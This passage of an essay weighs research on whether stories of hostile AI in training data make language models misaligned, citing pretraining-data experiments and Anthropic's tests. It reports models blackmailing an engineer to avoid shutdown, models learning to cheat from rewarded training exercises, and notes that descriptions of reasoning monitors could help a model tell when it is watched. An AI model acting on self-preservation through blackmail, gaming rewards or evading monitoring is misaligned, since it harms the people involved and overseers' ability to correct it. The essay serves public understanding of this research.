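| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results are strong evidence that good examples help and much weaker evidence that bad ones harm. Adding bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six percentage points in the scenarios they resembled, and had no effect in the rest. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 51% shows little or no preference for it.

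Removing text about AI had a larger effect. But the filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing hostile stories alone.

The bad examples in the experiment came to about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly as much text as 200,000 articles the length of *The New Yorker*'s profile of Altman. A single article, especially one about whether a chief executive tells the truth, can hardly affect a model. The added documents included imitation news reports, research papers and fiction, and the study doesn't show which kind had the most influence.

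### What later training removes

Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. When Tice and colleagues also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training included good examples.

After post-training, the model given extra examples of bad behaviour behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour may make a model easier to train out of it. However, when they added the bad examples only late in training, the increase in misalignment survived post-training. These results are too mixed to predict confidently how more frightening articles would affect a commercial model.

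The study may also understate how much a developer can correct. Its post-training safety data mostly concerned toxic content and misuse, while the test scenarios concerned deception and the pursuit of power. The researchers also left out several methods that leading developers use, and they could afford only one training run for each version. In the tests, the models chose between two written options, which is much simpler than working for hours with real tools.

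In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models acted as agents in a fictional company and could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, but that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done it in this test. The company wrote on X that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

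Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so it did not prepare Claude to act as an agent with tools. They think that when Claude was tested in that role, it treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that safety training had improved the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of how an AI behaves.

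The researchers then trained models on new stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefit lasted through further training.

This supports the idea that stories shape behaviour, but it doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail. Driving lessons, for example, can reduce accidents even if action films never caused any. A direct test would train a comparable model without the hostile stories and check whether it still resorts to blackmail. The Next Web (2026) made a stronger claim than the researchers when it wrote that Claude "did what the stories said it would do".

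Anthropic also has an interest in blaming the internet, since the company chose the training text and decided how to correct its effects. The people who wrote the stories had no say in either decision. To its credit, Anthropic admits that its later training failed to fix the problem.

Stories are also a poor explanation for some other kinds of misbehaviour. A model can learn to cheat from training exercises that reward cheating, even if it has never read about an evil robot. Amodei explained the hacking incidents of summer 2026 this way. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent this kind of learning.

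### Why silence would be a poor remedy

Even if stories about dangerous AI can make models more dangerous, writing fewer of them would have serious drawbacks and probably achieve little. Voters and lawmakers would know less about the risks, while decades of novels and films would still be available as training text. Researchers would also have less material to work with. Tice and colleagues had Claude write their test scenarios from articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety, so their experiment depended on people discussing these dangers in public.

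Developers can deal with the problem themselves by changing their training data. Adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than removing text about AI. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so nobody could write them without discussing the risk. Models trained on the examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. But developers can add the examples late. Adding them in the last 1% of initial training produced a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the researchers added them throughout.

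Filtering training data still makes sense for some material. Detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, for example, might help a future model work out when somebody is watching. A developer can leave those descriptions out of its training data while researchers continue to publish them for people to read.
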